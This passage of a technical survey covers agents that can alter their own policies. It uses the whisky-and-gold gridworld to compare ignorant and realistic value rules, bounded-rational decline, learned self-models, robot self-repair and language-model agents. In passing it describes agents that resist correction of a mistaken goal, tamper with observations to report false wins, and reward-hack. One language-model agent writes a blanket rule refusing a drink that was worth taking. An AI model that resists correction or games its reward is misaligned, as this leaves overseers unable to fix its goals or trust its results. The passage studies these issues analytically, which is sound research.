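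An ignorant agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful modification, so it may install a program that wrecks its performance.

Everitt and colleagues point out that it is logically possible for an agent to use this rule even if its world model includes self-modification, although they expect most ignorant agents to come from dualistic designs. Whether an agent follows the rule depends on whether it uses its knowledge of a modification when it computes values.

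An ignorant agent prefers to drink the whisky because it brings 5 points and lies on a shorter route. In the theorem, by contrast, the modification itself brings no reward, so the agent has nothing to gain from it.

### Why a realistic agent makes only harmless changes

If an agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal under the realistic rule, then at every later step the agent's current policy picks an action as good as the one π₁ would have picked, as measured by the original utility function (Theorem 16).

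The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the present policy acts optimally but installs a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent could have taken the same action in the world and named π₁ as its successor instead. This would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. Since the agent gives every observation a positive probability, the alternative has a higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the present policy is optimal. So the successor must act optimally after every observation, and the same argument applies to its own successor.

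The agent may still modify itself, for example by installing a faster program that chooses the same chess moves. Its utility function needs no penalty for self-modification, which Everitt and colleagues count as an advantage because a penalty that spares useful changes may be difficult to write.

The guarantee covers only the histories that the agent actually reaches. A chess agent that always opens with a pawn could install a successor that cannot play competently after opening with a knight. This does no harm as long as the environment carries out the agent's moves. If a fault made the agent open with a knight, the successor could play badly without contradicting the theorem. An agent that satisfies the theorem may therefore be poor at recovering from situations that its own policy would avoid.

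"Harmless" also means harmless by the original utility function, which may not be what the designer wants. Exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, so a realistic agent may turn itself into one that never explores. The agent also resists attempts to correct a mistaken goal, because it judges the correction by its original utility function. The theorem also doesn't prevent the chess agent from tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, because that changes the agent's observations, not its utility function.

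### What earlier proofs had shown

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent also chooses its action and next policy together, picking the pair with the highest value. He proved that this agent always keeps its current policy (Proposition 4).

His proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better now, it would also be strictly better after at least one observation. At that point it would have to choose a better pair than Hibbard's agent does, which is impossible because Hibbard's agent already picks the best available pair.

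Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, on the grounds that a change without any gain isn't worth the effort, so the agent keeps its policy whenever there is a tie. Hibbard's proposition therefore shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but other optimal policies might break ties differently. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy under the realistic rule is safe, however it breaks ties. They add that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent that stays the same whenever it is indifferent never modifies itself, even though it has no model of why modification could be harmful.

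Hibbard explains that an agent would still improve its beliefs, although Hibbard's result seems to imply that it would refuse. An agent can't use its existing beliefs about the future to judge whether different beliefs would predict better. Instead, it revises its beliefs by looking back at what has happened, and this learning is already part of the agent's definition.

According to Everitt and colleagues, Orseau and Ring's 2011 agent also values the future in a way equivalent to the realistic rule. Yet it accepts the Simpleton Gambit, in which it gives up its ability to choose for a high reward. The two results are compatible because the environment in the gambit reads the agent's code and rewards the change, whereas Theorem 16 assumes that rewards and observations don't depend on modifications. Hibbard's proposition also excludes the gambit, since it assumes that the environment can't read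 or write the agent's program.

### How the value functions relate to learning rules

The theorems concern agents that plan with a known model, but the same distinction applies to the learning rules in the earlier sections. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that Q-learning behaves as if it will always act optimally in the future, so it effectively disregards any change to its software or policy. In this respect, it values the future as an ignorant agent does.

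By the same reasoning, Empirical Sarsa comes close to the realistic rule, although this is an inference from the two formulas that neither paper states. Both formulas calculate future value using the policy that will actually produce the actions. Empirical Sarsa does not account for alterations at the current step, but this makes no difference in Everitt and colleagues' model, where a modification takes effect only from the next step.

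In the corridor, drinking has an ignorant value of 50 and a realistic value of 26, while the detour has a value of 43. A realistic agent would therefore take the detour in its first episode, but Empirical Sarsa has to get drunk many times before its estimate for drinking falls to 26.

The resemblance also ends if the modification changes the goal. Empirical Sarsa learns from whatever reward enters its update. If the chess agent learned this way and the bug fixed that reward at 1, it would learn that the bug leads to the highest possible return. Empirical Sarsa is thus hedonistic about its future reward, although it is realistic about its future policy. Everitt, Lea and Hutter make the related point that agents without a model of the environment fail to evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function.

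### What the built-in solution takes for granted

The model gives the agent the information that the whisky drinker lacks, namely what each action will do to its policy. To build such an agent, a designer would have to list the possible alterations and their effects beforehand, or give the agent a way to learn them.

The agent also has to be free to refuse a modification without giving up anything else. The proof of Theorem 16 relies on this when it compares a bad successor with π₁ after the same move in the world. The agent in the corridor doesn't have this freedom, because it can't step on the flask and stay sober. If the whisky's reward were large enough, a realistic agent would drink it, as Sarsa would, and end up with a much worse policy than it started with. Everitt and colleagues present their model as a worst case because the agent can make any modification it likes, but being able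 to decline them all makes the agent's problem easier.

Beliefs and utilities must not depend on modifications either. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It fails whenever something in the environment inspects the agent. For instance, the supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's Simulation-Oversight environment reacts to what the agent's policy would do in a simulation, so installing a different policy changes what happens next even if the agent makes the same moves.

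Another idealisation is that the agent has unlimited computing power. To value a successor, it has to work out what that program would do in every situation the program might meet, then compare the result with every alternative. The successor can be as complicated as the agent itself.

Finally, Everitt and colleagues model only the changes an agent makes to itself, not those made by someone else, such as a designer who rewrites the agent or changes it back. A cosmic ray that corrupts a Mars rover's memory also falls outside the model, because none of the rover's actions specifies the resulting policy.

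### Agents that choose imperfectly

Any real agent makes some mistakes, so *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps Everitt and colleagues' model but relaxes the assumption that the agent always finds the best action. Its ε-optimiser may fall short of the best achievable value by up to ε.

They prove that its performance can deteriorate exponentially. At step t, the policy then in charge can be worse than the original policy by as much as

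min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The reason is that discounting hides distant losses. An agent at step 1 multiplies a loss at step t by γ^(t−1), so a large loss far in the future uses up very little of the permitted error. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum value of 10, the formula gives these limits:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
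| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 and later | 10 |

A simple example from the paper nearly reaches the limit. At each step, the agent can work and earn 1 or do nothing and earn 0. Each policy installs the next one in a long series. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies work and all the later ones do nothing, so the agent earns nothing from step 45 onwards. Discounted to the first step, the lost reward is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 = 0.097, which is within the permitted error of 0.1.

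Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same relative error of 1%, the possible loss becomes total only at step 460. Tětek and colleagues note that the result is not a concern if the designer values the future at the discounted rate. But designers often discount because plans that look far ahead are too hard to compute, and they still care how the agent behaves later.

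The formula limits the average loss, and the loss in a particular case can be much worse. Suppose the first observation is a rare warning signal with a probability of 1%, and the agent installs a successor that responds to the signal in the wrong way forever. This costs 9 points when the signal appears but only 0.09 on average, so an ε-optimiser may do it. (The paper describes this kind of example but swaps the common observation with the rare one.)

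An agent that can't modify itself could earn exactly the same rewards as the series of policies if its single fixed policy counted its steps and stopped working after the 44th. Tětek and colleagues rule this out because they expect a fixed ε-optimiser to stay within ε of the best value in every situation it meets, whereas the self-modifying agent has to meet that standard only at the start. This difference makes sense if the original policy is a planner that makes a small error each time it runs, since replacing the planner also removes its limit on errors. The exponential loss then depends on the agent's freedom to install successors that don't have to meet the original standard.

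Other imperfections do not build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always take the action they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment or too low a discount factor. If the utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ), with or without self-modification. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 can reduce total utility by up to 0.2 out of a possible 10. This limit is the same at every step because the agent never installs a successor it judges to be worse, so its successors repeat its mistakes without adding to them.

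That reassurance doesn't extend to an agent with a faulty self-model. In the paper, the agent can be wrong about what the environment will do, but it knows exactly which policy each action installs. An agent that thought whisky was harmless would be wrong about how drinking changes its policy.

These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that most agents would decline this far. They ask whether an agent that knew how error-prone it was would be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that the same errors would affect its reasoning about this question.

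They also correct Theorem 16. By setting ε to zero, they recover the theorem with a shorter proof, but they conclude that it holds only "almost surely", meaning that it may fail on histories of probability zero. The correction seems to make no difference under both papers' stated assumptions. If there are finitely many observations and each has a positive probability, then every finite sequence of them does too, which leaves no exceptions. Exceptions could arise only if the agent considers some observations impossible.

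### Changes that look good on limited evidence

An agent may know which program a modification installs and still misjudge how well that program will perform. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this problem for systems that learn to classify data and can change their own learning method. Their agent computes its utility from limited evidence and makes any change that it can prove will immediately raise that utility.

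In one of their examples, the agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes with a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever doing so increases its utility. With ten data points, a polynomial of degree nine can match any set of labels, even random ones. Each increase in degree may therefore look like progress even though the agent is only memorising its data.

Wang and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the rules it could reach by modifying itself. They propose allowing a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the new family of rules below a complexity cap that depends on the amount of data. Their proofs assume independent examples drawn from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee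 doesn't carry over directly to a reinforcement-learning agent, whose actions affect what it sees next.

### A partial version in working agents

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, bring part of the realistic rule into ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Their target is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. They treat each new experience as a possible modification, because learning from it will change the agent's later behaviour. (For Everitt and colleagues, ordinary learning is not a self-modification.)

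When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps. It then runs both policies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, which stay frozen during the comparison. The agent keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score. The method follows the realistic rule because it predicts the policy that a change would produce and evaluates that policy by the agent's current standards.

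If the scores are always within ε of the true return, the method rejects every experience that would make the policy worse by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would improve it by more than 2ε. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a small ε in general.

The tests covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one gridworld, the agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives it 5 points each time it presses the cell. An ordinary learner exploits the cell and moves the box the wrong way. The new method rejected the experiences that led to this behaviour, and across all seven tasks it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

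The designer still has to provide a lot. The agent needs initial data free of reward hacking, which came from safe copies of the gridworlds and from random behaviour in the robot tasks. In the main experiments, the method also used the environment's true dynamics to run the two policies. For the tomato garden, Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model whose output the bucket couldn't distort.

The tests did not include the whisky grid, which poses a different problem because its rewards are genuine and the whisky disrupts the agent's choice of actions. Comparing the two copies could reveal that disruption only if the test runs imposed the same random moves after a drink and lasted long enough for the harm to show.

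## Learning a self-model from experience

Everitt and colleagues assumed that an agent knows which policy each of its actions will install, and left open how it could learn this. One way is to record its actions along with its observations and learn to predict both. If its moves become erratic whenever it drinks whisky, it can learn that pattern. Several idealised agents work this way, although they were designed for other purposes. A learned self-model can keep such an agent away from the whisky only if the agent uses the model when it plans, and usually only after the agent has drunk some and sobered up.

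### An agent that is unsure of its own policy

AIXI, the theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment, has no self-model. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced a variant called Self-AIXI that has to learn its own policy. It keeps a weighted list of environments it might be in and a separate weighted list of policies it might be running. Each time it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the action. The weighted average of these policies, written ζ, is its self-model. The weighted average of the environments is ξ. Self-AIXI then chooses

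a = arg max_a Q(h, a)

where h is the history so far, and Q(h, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in ξ and then behaving as ζ predicts.

AIXI searches through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI compares only the actions it could take now and relies on its self-model to predict its later ones. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

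Although Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead, its predictions come to include its later choices, because its self-model gradually learns that the agent always picks the action that looks best. Catt and colleagues report a proof that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the proof makes unjustified assumptions, and proposes a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random and provably comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour in the long run.

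### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) merge the two lists into one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that predicts the agent's next action as well as its next observation and reward. They call an agent that learns this way an embedded Bayesian agent, and designed it mainly to study how agents that predict one another can cooperate.

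Let λ be a universe and w(λ) the weight the agent gives it. The weighted average of all the universes, ρ, has two parts:

self-model: ρ(a | h)

environment model: ρ(e | h, a)

The agent updates the weight of each universe λ twice per step. After it takes action a, it multiplies the weight by λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h), so a universe gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than ρ did. After it receives observation and reward e, it multiplies the weight by λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

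An example with invented numbers shows how such an agent could discover what whisky does to it. Suppose an agent in the six-cell corridor considers two possible universes that are identical until it drinks. In the harmless universe, it then moves right 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% of the time. In the harmful universe, it then moves right 32.5% of the time and in each other direction 22.5% of the time. The agent initially gives the harmful universe a probability of 1%.

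Sober experience doesn't change the probability of the harmful universe, because the agent behaves the same way in both universes when sober. Once the agent has drunk, each move in a wrong direction multiplies the odds of the harmful universe by 22.5. Its probability is 19% after one such move, 84% after two, and 99% after three. A move to the right cuts the odds to about a third of their previous value.

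All this evidence comes from the agent's own actions. Its observations add nothing, because moving right takes it one cell to the right in both universes. A standard Bayesian agent updates its beliefs only when it receives an observation or a reward, so it would learn nothing from its own staggering.

### The grain of truth

An agent can learn the true universe only if its hypotheses allow for it. The usual condition is that they contain a grain of truth. If υ is the true universe, there must be a constant C above zero such that, for every possible history h,

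ρ(h) ≥ C υ(h)

This holds whenever υ is on the agent's list with a weight above zero, since C can then be that weight.

Meulemans and colleagues show that if the condition holds, the agent's predictions about its entire future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The result doesn't require the world to stay the same over time, and unlike the convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa, it doesn't require the agent to visit every state and action infinitely often. It holds whatever policy produces the actions, so the true universe may include the random moves that follow a drink.

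The guarantee covers only the history the agent experiences. An agent that never drinks can be wrong about whisky forever, because none of its predictions about its sober life turn out false.

The condition is also hard to meet, because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its list of hypotheses. If a designer works out the agent's policy and adds the matching universe to the list, the addition changes the agent's beliefs, which may change its policy. The added universe may then no longer be the true one.

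Wyeth and Hutter study what can go wrong if a designer ignores this problem. They define "joint AIXI", which predicts actions and observations as a single sequence using the universal distribution. This distribution averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any program it considers, so its own behaviour may lie outside its hypotheses. Since little can be proved about the actions it would take, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst possible sequence of actions.

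In a simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI provably never learns this rule properly. The total probability it assigns to the correct answers falls to zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions to add up to 1 partly fixes this failure. They otherwise add up to less than 1 because the universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned, to allow for programs that stop producing output. With rescaling, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment in the class Wyeth and Hutter consider, whatever actions it takes. They think this probably doesn't extend to environments with chance events, but leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, so they have shown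 only that its learning isn't guaranteed.

The agent is hard to predict because no program on joint AIXI's list can fully reproduce its sober reasoning. The whisky isn't the cause, since a program can easily describe moves drawn at random.

One solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Meulemans and colleagues use such oracles to construct a list of hypotheses that contains every computable universe and universes containing their own agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues also define an alternative oracle that answers questions about ρ directly, but it limits how far ahead the agent can plan.

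None of these agents can run on a real computer. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations, such as neural networks, to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how quickly the benefits would fade. They also list safe self-modification among the problems their theory leaves open.

### How the agent would value the whisky

Meulemans and colleagues don't discuss the whisky, but their definitions imply what their agents would do in the corridor. The values below are inferred from those definitions and assume that the agent records the moves the environment executes, has drunk often enough to predict its drunken moves accurately, and hardly discounts later rewards. As before, the detour is worth 43 points.

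Their embedded Bayes-optimal agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. To evaluate a policy, it removes the self-model from ρ and puts that policy in its place:

ρ^π(h) = the product over all steps of π(a | earlier history) × ρ(e | earlier history, a)

Meulemans and colleagues point out that this agent ignores its self-model when it plans. Its environment model correctly predicts that moving right takes the agent one cell to the right, and the agent assumes it will make that move every time. It therefore values drinking at 50 and drinks, although its self-model correctly predicts that it will move right only about a third of the time. In this respect it resembles the "ignorant" agents of Everitt and colleagues.

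Their one-step planner, adapted from Self-AIXI, does use the self-model. It values an action by adding the immediate reward to the reward it expects if it then behaves as the self-model predicts. Since the self-model predicts the drunken walk to the gold, the agent correctly values drinking at 26 and takes the detour. Self-AIXI would do the same, provided its list of policies includes one that becomes erratic after a drink.

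Empirical Sarsa reaches the same value, but the one-step planner should need fewer drinks because it doesn't have to pass the harm back through its estimates one step at a time. In the two-universe example, the planner prefers the detour once it assigns the harmful universe a probability above 29%. Two wrong moves are enough for this if no moves to the right come between them.

Meulemans and colleagues also define planners that look k steps ahead. Such an agent assumes that it will choose the best action at each of the next k steps, and it uses its self-model only for what follows. For drinking in the corridor, this gives:

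| Steps planned, including the drink | Value of drinking | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | Detour |
| 2 | 30.2 | Detour |
| 3 | 35.9 | Detour |
| 4 | 42.6 | Detour |
| 5 or more | 50.0 | Drink |

Planning further ahead makes the agent do worse. With k = 3, it assumes that it will walk straight from the whisky in cell 1 to cell 3, and it allows for random moves only over the last two cells. With k = 5, it assumes that it will walk straight to the gold, so it never uses its self-model.

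Longer plans normally help when the environment doesn't alter the agent's actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose planning horizon grows without limit approach the best response to their beliefs. They prove a similar result for a fixed horizon, under further conditions that may not hold. Both proofs assume that the agent's own choices produce its actions, which is false when whisky alters those actions. A designer who wants a self-model to guard against alterations must therefore check which planned actions the agent will still control before adding more planning.

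Recording intended moves avoids this problem, as it did for Q-learning, and every planner in the table then values drinking at 26. But the self-model no longer contributes to the result, because it predicts only which moves the agent will intend.

### Alterations that happen only once

If the whisky's effect is permanent, an agent that learns its self-model from the first drink learns it too late to avoid the effect. The convergence theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the agent will accurately predict its own impaired behavior from then on.

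The theory also limits a Bayesian learner's total prediction error. The limit is proportional to log(1/w), where w is the weight the agent initially gave to the truth, so lowering w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. This is reassuring if all errors are about equally harmful, but it offers little protection if a single error can disable the agent.

Whether an agent should risk a first drink depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose it has 100 episodes left in the corridor and believes with probability q that the whisky is harmful. One drink will settle the question. If the whisky turns out to be harmless, the agent gains 7 points in each of the 100 episodes. If the whisky is harmful, the agent loses L points in total. Drinking once is worthwhile if

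700 (1 − q) > L q

which means that q is below 700 / (700 + L). The result depends heavily on how long the harm lasts:

| If the whisky is harmful | Total loss | Drink if the probability of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| The effect ends with the episode | 17 | 98% |
| The agent's moves stay random | 1,906 | 27% |
| The agent stops working | 4,296 | 14% |

In the second row, the agent loses 17 points in the first episode. It then starts every later episode drunk in cell 0 and earns about 24 points instead of 43. In the third row, it collects 4 points and never earns anything again.

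If the effect wears off, a well-informed agent would risk trying the whisky even when almost sure that it is harmful. If the effect is permanent, the agent should be far more cautious. But whether it survives depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. An agent that starts with only a 1% suspicion that the whisky is harmful drinks in all three cases, even if it plans accurately.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't supply the right prior. AIXI and related agents give more weight to universes with short descriptions. A universe in which whisky has no special effect is usually simpler to describe than one in which whisky changes how the agent moves, so these agents would tend to start out assuming that the whisky is safe.

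Deliberate exploration increases the risk. The version of Self-AIXI in *A Model-Free Universal AI* acts at random with a fixed probability. If that probability is 4% and the agent passes next to the flask once per episode, with four directions to choose from, it has a 1% chance of drinking by accident in each episode and a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 episodes. If the agent never stops exploring, it will almost certainly drink eventually.

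A proof that an agent becomes optimal in the long run doesn't rule out the agent incapacitating itself. Meulemans and colleagues discuss earlier work by Cohen and others on agents that explore enough to become optimal in every environment they consider. Such exploration can leave an agent unable to affect anything, and every policy is then equally good and so counts as optimal.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a catastrophe. Since it never departs, it never finds out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues call these beliefs "dogmatic". They prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best and is never contradicted by what the agent sees. They add that embedded agents may be especially prone to this, because they can treat the act of departing from their habits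 as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

A dogmatic belief that whisky is bad would keep the agent sober, but the same kind of belief about the detour would keep it drinking. Because the agent avoids what it fears, it can't learn from experience whether the fear is justified, so it needs information from elsewhere.

### Learning about an alteration without undergoing it

The simplest source of evidence is a warning. Suppose designers put a warning label on 90% of harmful flasks but, by mistake, on 5% of harmless ones. For an agent that knows these figures, a label multiplies the odds of harm by 18. If the agent first thought a flask had a 1% chance of being harmful, the label raises that to 15%. The agent would then avoid a flask that might stop it working, but not one that might make its moves permanently random. A second, independent warning would raise the probability to 77%, and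 the agent would avoid that flask too.

The agent can use a label only if it already knows what labels mean. It could learn this from alterations that wear off, or its designer could build the knowledge in. The rule of Klima and colleagues, described earlier, takes the second approach, because the designer specifies the chance of losing control in each state.

Watching another agent could also help. Meulemans and colleagues let beliefs about the agent and beliefs about the rest of the universe depend on each other, for instance because two machines run the same program. They measure the link by comparing the weight of a whole universe with the weights of its policy π and its environment ν taken separately:

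S = log [ w(λ) / ( w(π) w(ν) ) ]

S is zero if the agent treats the two as unrelated.

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that whisky would affect it, and the same chance that whisky would affect another robot of the same make. It assigns a 45% probability to both being affected, 45% to neither, and 5% to each case where only one is affected. For the case where both are affected, S is log₂(0.45 / 0.25), or about 0.85 bits. If the robot sees the other one drink whisky and stagger, the probability that whisky would affect it too rises from 50% to 90%, even though it has drunk none itself.

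Self-AIXI couldn't make this inference in the same way. It updates its beliefs about its own policy only when it acts, so seeing another robot stagger doesn't change the weights it gives to the policies on its list.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring short programs always contains links of this kind. Intuitively, a universe with two similar agents needs only one description of the part they share. They use this result to explain how agents can predict one another and cooperate. One can infer from their theory that an agent could also use these links to learn from another machine's accident, but they haven't tested this.

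In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies environments with traps, mistakes that an agent can't undo. Her agent may hand some decisions to an advisor who stays out of traps. She proves an upper bound on the total reward the agent loses while learning, without assuming that the environment resets. The proof covers only Markov decision processes with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

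In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that judges each policy by its worst result among a set of plausible world models. When the outlook seems too poor, the agent can let a mentor act instead. They prove that, under an assumption about the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an unprecedented event. The agent also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

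If the mentor never drinks, drinking would remain unprecedented, so the pessimistic agent should leave the flask alone even without knowing what whisky does. It would also leave a harmless flask alone and miss the 7 points per episode from drinking it. Both results assume that the agent is separate from its environment, so they would apply to the whisky only if the designer counted the random moves as part of the environment.

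### Robots that learn about their own bodies

The closest practical evidence comes from robotics, but roboticists usually use "self-model" to mean a model of the robot's body that predicts how it will move in response to a command. Such a model doesn't predict which command the robot will choose.

In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that had to work out how its parts fitted together. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted and generated several models of its body that fitted the data. It then chose a movement for which those models predicted different results, so that it could tell which of them were wrong. After several rounds, it used the best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models and found a different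 gait.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that recovers from damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot was damaged, a search in simulation found about 13,000 different ways for it to walk and recorded how well each should work. After an injury, the robot tries the most promising gait and measures its speed. If the gait does badly, the robot lowers its predictions for similar gaits and tries a different kind. In tests with five types of damage, including missing legs, it found a working gait in under two minutes. The same method worked for a robotic arm with joints broken in 14 different ways.

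In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) trained robots to model their own shape and movement from short videos of themselves. The robots used the simulation to plan movements. They could also detect changes in their bodies and adapt to damage.

All three studies show robots recovering from damage. The researchers caused the damage, so the robots had no opportunity to avoid it, and their models did not connect any action with a later injury. The damage also left the robots' decision-making intact. A robot with a missing leg can still send any command it chooses, but the command has a different effect. The robot is therefore more like the agent with swapped controls in an earlier section than the drunk agent, and it can adapt in the same way, by recording each command and learning what it now does.

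The robots could also experiment safely after the damage, because each failed gait took only a few seconds and their memory and learning program were intact. Cully and colleagues' robot drew on thousands of gaits that it had tried only in simulation, which shows that a simulator can replace much of a real machine's trial and error. An agent could in principle learn about fatal accidents in the same way, but only those whose causes the simulator's designer has thought to include.

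To test avoidance, researchers would have to give a robot a choice like the one in the corridor, between a short route that might damage it and a longer one that is safe. The robot would need a model of how its actions lead to damage as well as a model of its body. If the damage could reach its computer, the robot would also have to predict how that damage would change its own choices.

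## Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, which began with no knowledge of the world, it has already learned a great deal from that text, probably including that whisky makes people unsteady. When a language model runs as an agent, its policy depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on the text and software around it, such as its instructions, its notes from earlier tasks and the tools it can call.

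Two studies from 2026 put language-model agents in the whisky and gold grid. The whisky in this grid can disturb the agent's moves but can't change its weights or notes. Other experiments change the weights or notes directly and measure whether the agent stays safe.

### An agent that writes its own rules

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, by Víctor Gallego, tests whether an agent can work out a safety rule from very little feedback. The model's weights stay fixed, and everything the agent learns goes into a short text, the specification, which forms part of its instructions. The first specification only tells the agent to navigate to the target efficiently.

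In each round, the model plays three episodes, planning each one as a complete list of moves before the episode starts. It then reads feedback on the episodes and rewrites the specification. The feedback includes the reward and a one-bit warning for any dangerous step, but doesn't explain the danger. In the whisky grid, the warning appears when the agent takes the whisky.

Gallego ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for three rounds each, with three random seeds. The models received a map and the rules of movement. Their instructions described the whisky as an item, W, worth 5 points, and did not mention that it would randomise 90% of later moves. Three simpler methods served as comparisons. The median results in the last round were the same for both models:

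| Method | Average reward | Warnings in three episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed specification, with an instruction to reason step by step | 1 | 3 |
| Specification rewritten from reward alone | 44 | 0 |
| Specification rewritten from reward and warnings | 44 | 0 |

Agents that could not rewrite their specification drank in every episode, while those that could drank in the first round and then took the detour. Gallego explains that losing reward to the random moves was enough for these agents to learn not to drink, without any warnings.

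The loss from drinking was unusually large, however, at 43 points compared with 17 in the corridor example. The failing agents scored 1 with every seed, which is odd for agents that move at random. The length of their plans probably explains it. The straight route takes four moves, so an agent that collects the whisky but stops short of the gold after four moves scores 5 − 4 = 1. If the random moves are spread evenly over the four directions, the three moves after the drink all lead toward the gold only about 3% of the time. In the original test, a drunk agent can keep moving for up to 100 steps, so it has a good chance of reaching the gold by accident. Here it seems to have run out of planned moves.

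A model that plans every move beforehand also can't correct for moves that go wrong, because it doesn't observe their results until the episode is over.

The rule Claude wrote treats W as a wall "regardless of apparent reward" and makes no reference to random moves. An agent that follows it would also refuse a weaker drink that was worth taking, such as one that raised the exploration rate to 0.5 in the corridor. It would never discover this mistake because it no longer drinks.

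Gallego also built a software-writing version of the problem, in which the agent can install a plugin that earns 5 points but corrupts 90% of its later actions. With fixed instructions, both models installed the plugin in every episode of the last round and averaged −3 points. After rewriting their specifications, neither installed it and both scored 43 points, again with or without warnings.

### Models that saw only the map

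*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, by Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao, gives the agent even less information. The prompt contains the grid as text, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and a record of the last four steps. It doesn't explain the other symbols, the goal or the rewards. Çağatan and Zhao left these out to make the models less likely to recognise a published test and imitate the safe answer.

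Each model chose one move at a time, so it could react to what happened. With no training on the task, it played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, split across five random seeds. Çağatan and Zhao describe the whisky grid as "near-solved" by all four models. They estimate the highest possible score at about 45 and attribute the strong results to a reward that matches the task's real objective.

The scores suggest a different explanation. A sober agent can earn at most 44 points, and an agent that drinks can earn at most 51. A model that averages more than 44 must therefore have drunk in some episodes, and simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible number:

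| Model | Average score | Fewest episodes with a drink, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.81 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.87 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.06 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 44.17 | 3 |

GPT-5-mini, the best scorer, drank in more than half of its episodes, but the whisky probably did not randomise its moves. Even if it drank every time, its average score of 47.87 means that it reached the gold in about seven steps, whereas a drunk agent in the corridor needs 28 steps after the drink.

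The whisky was probably harmless in this study. In the environment Leike and colleagues published, the agent has to apply the higher exploration rate itself. A language-model agent that doesn't can collect the 5 points for drinking and walk straight on to the gold. Drinking is then the right decision, so the score can't show whether the model would avoid a real loss of control.

### What the whisky tests can measure

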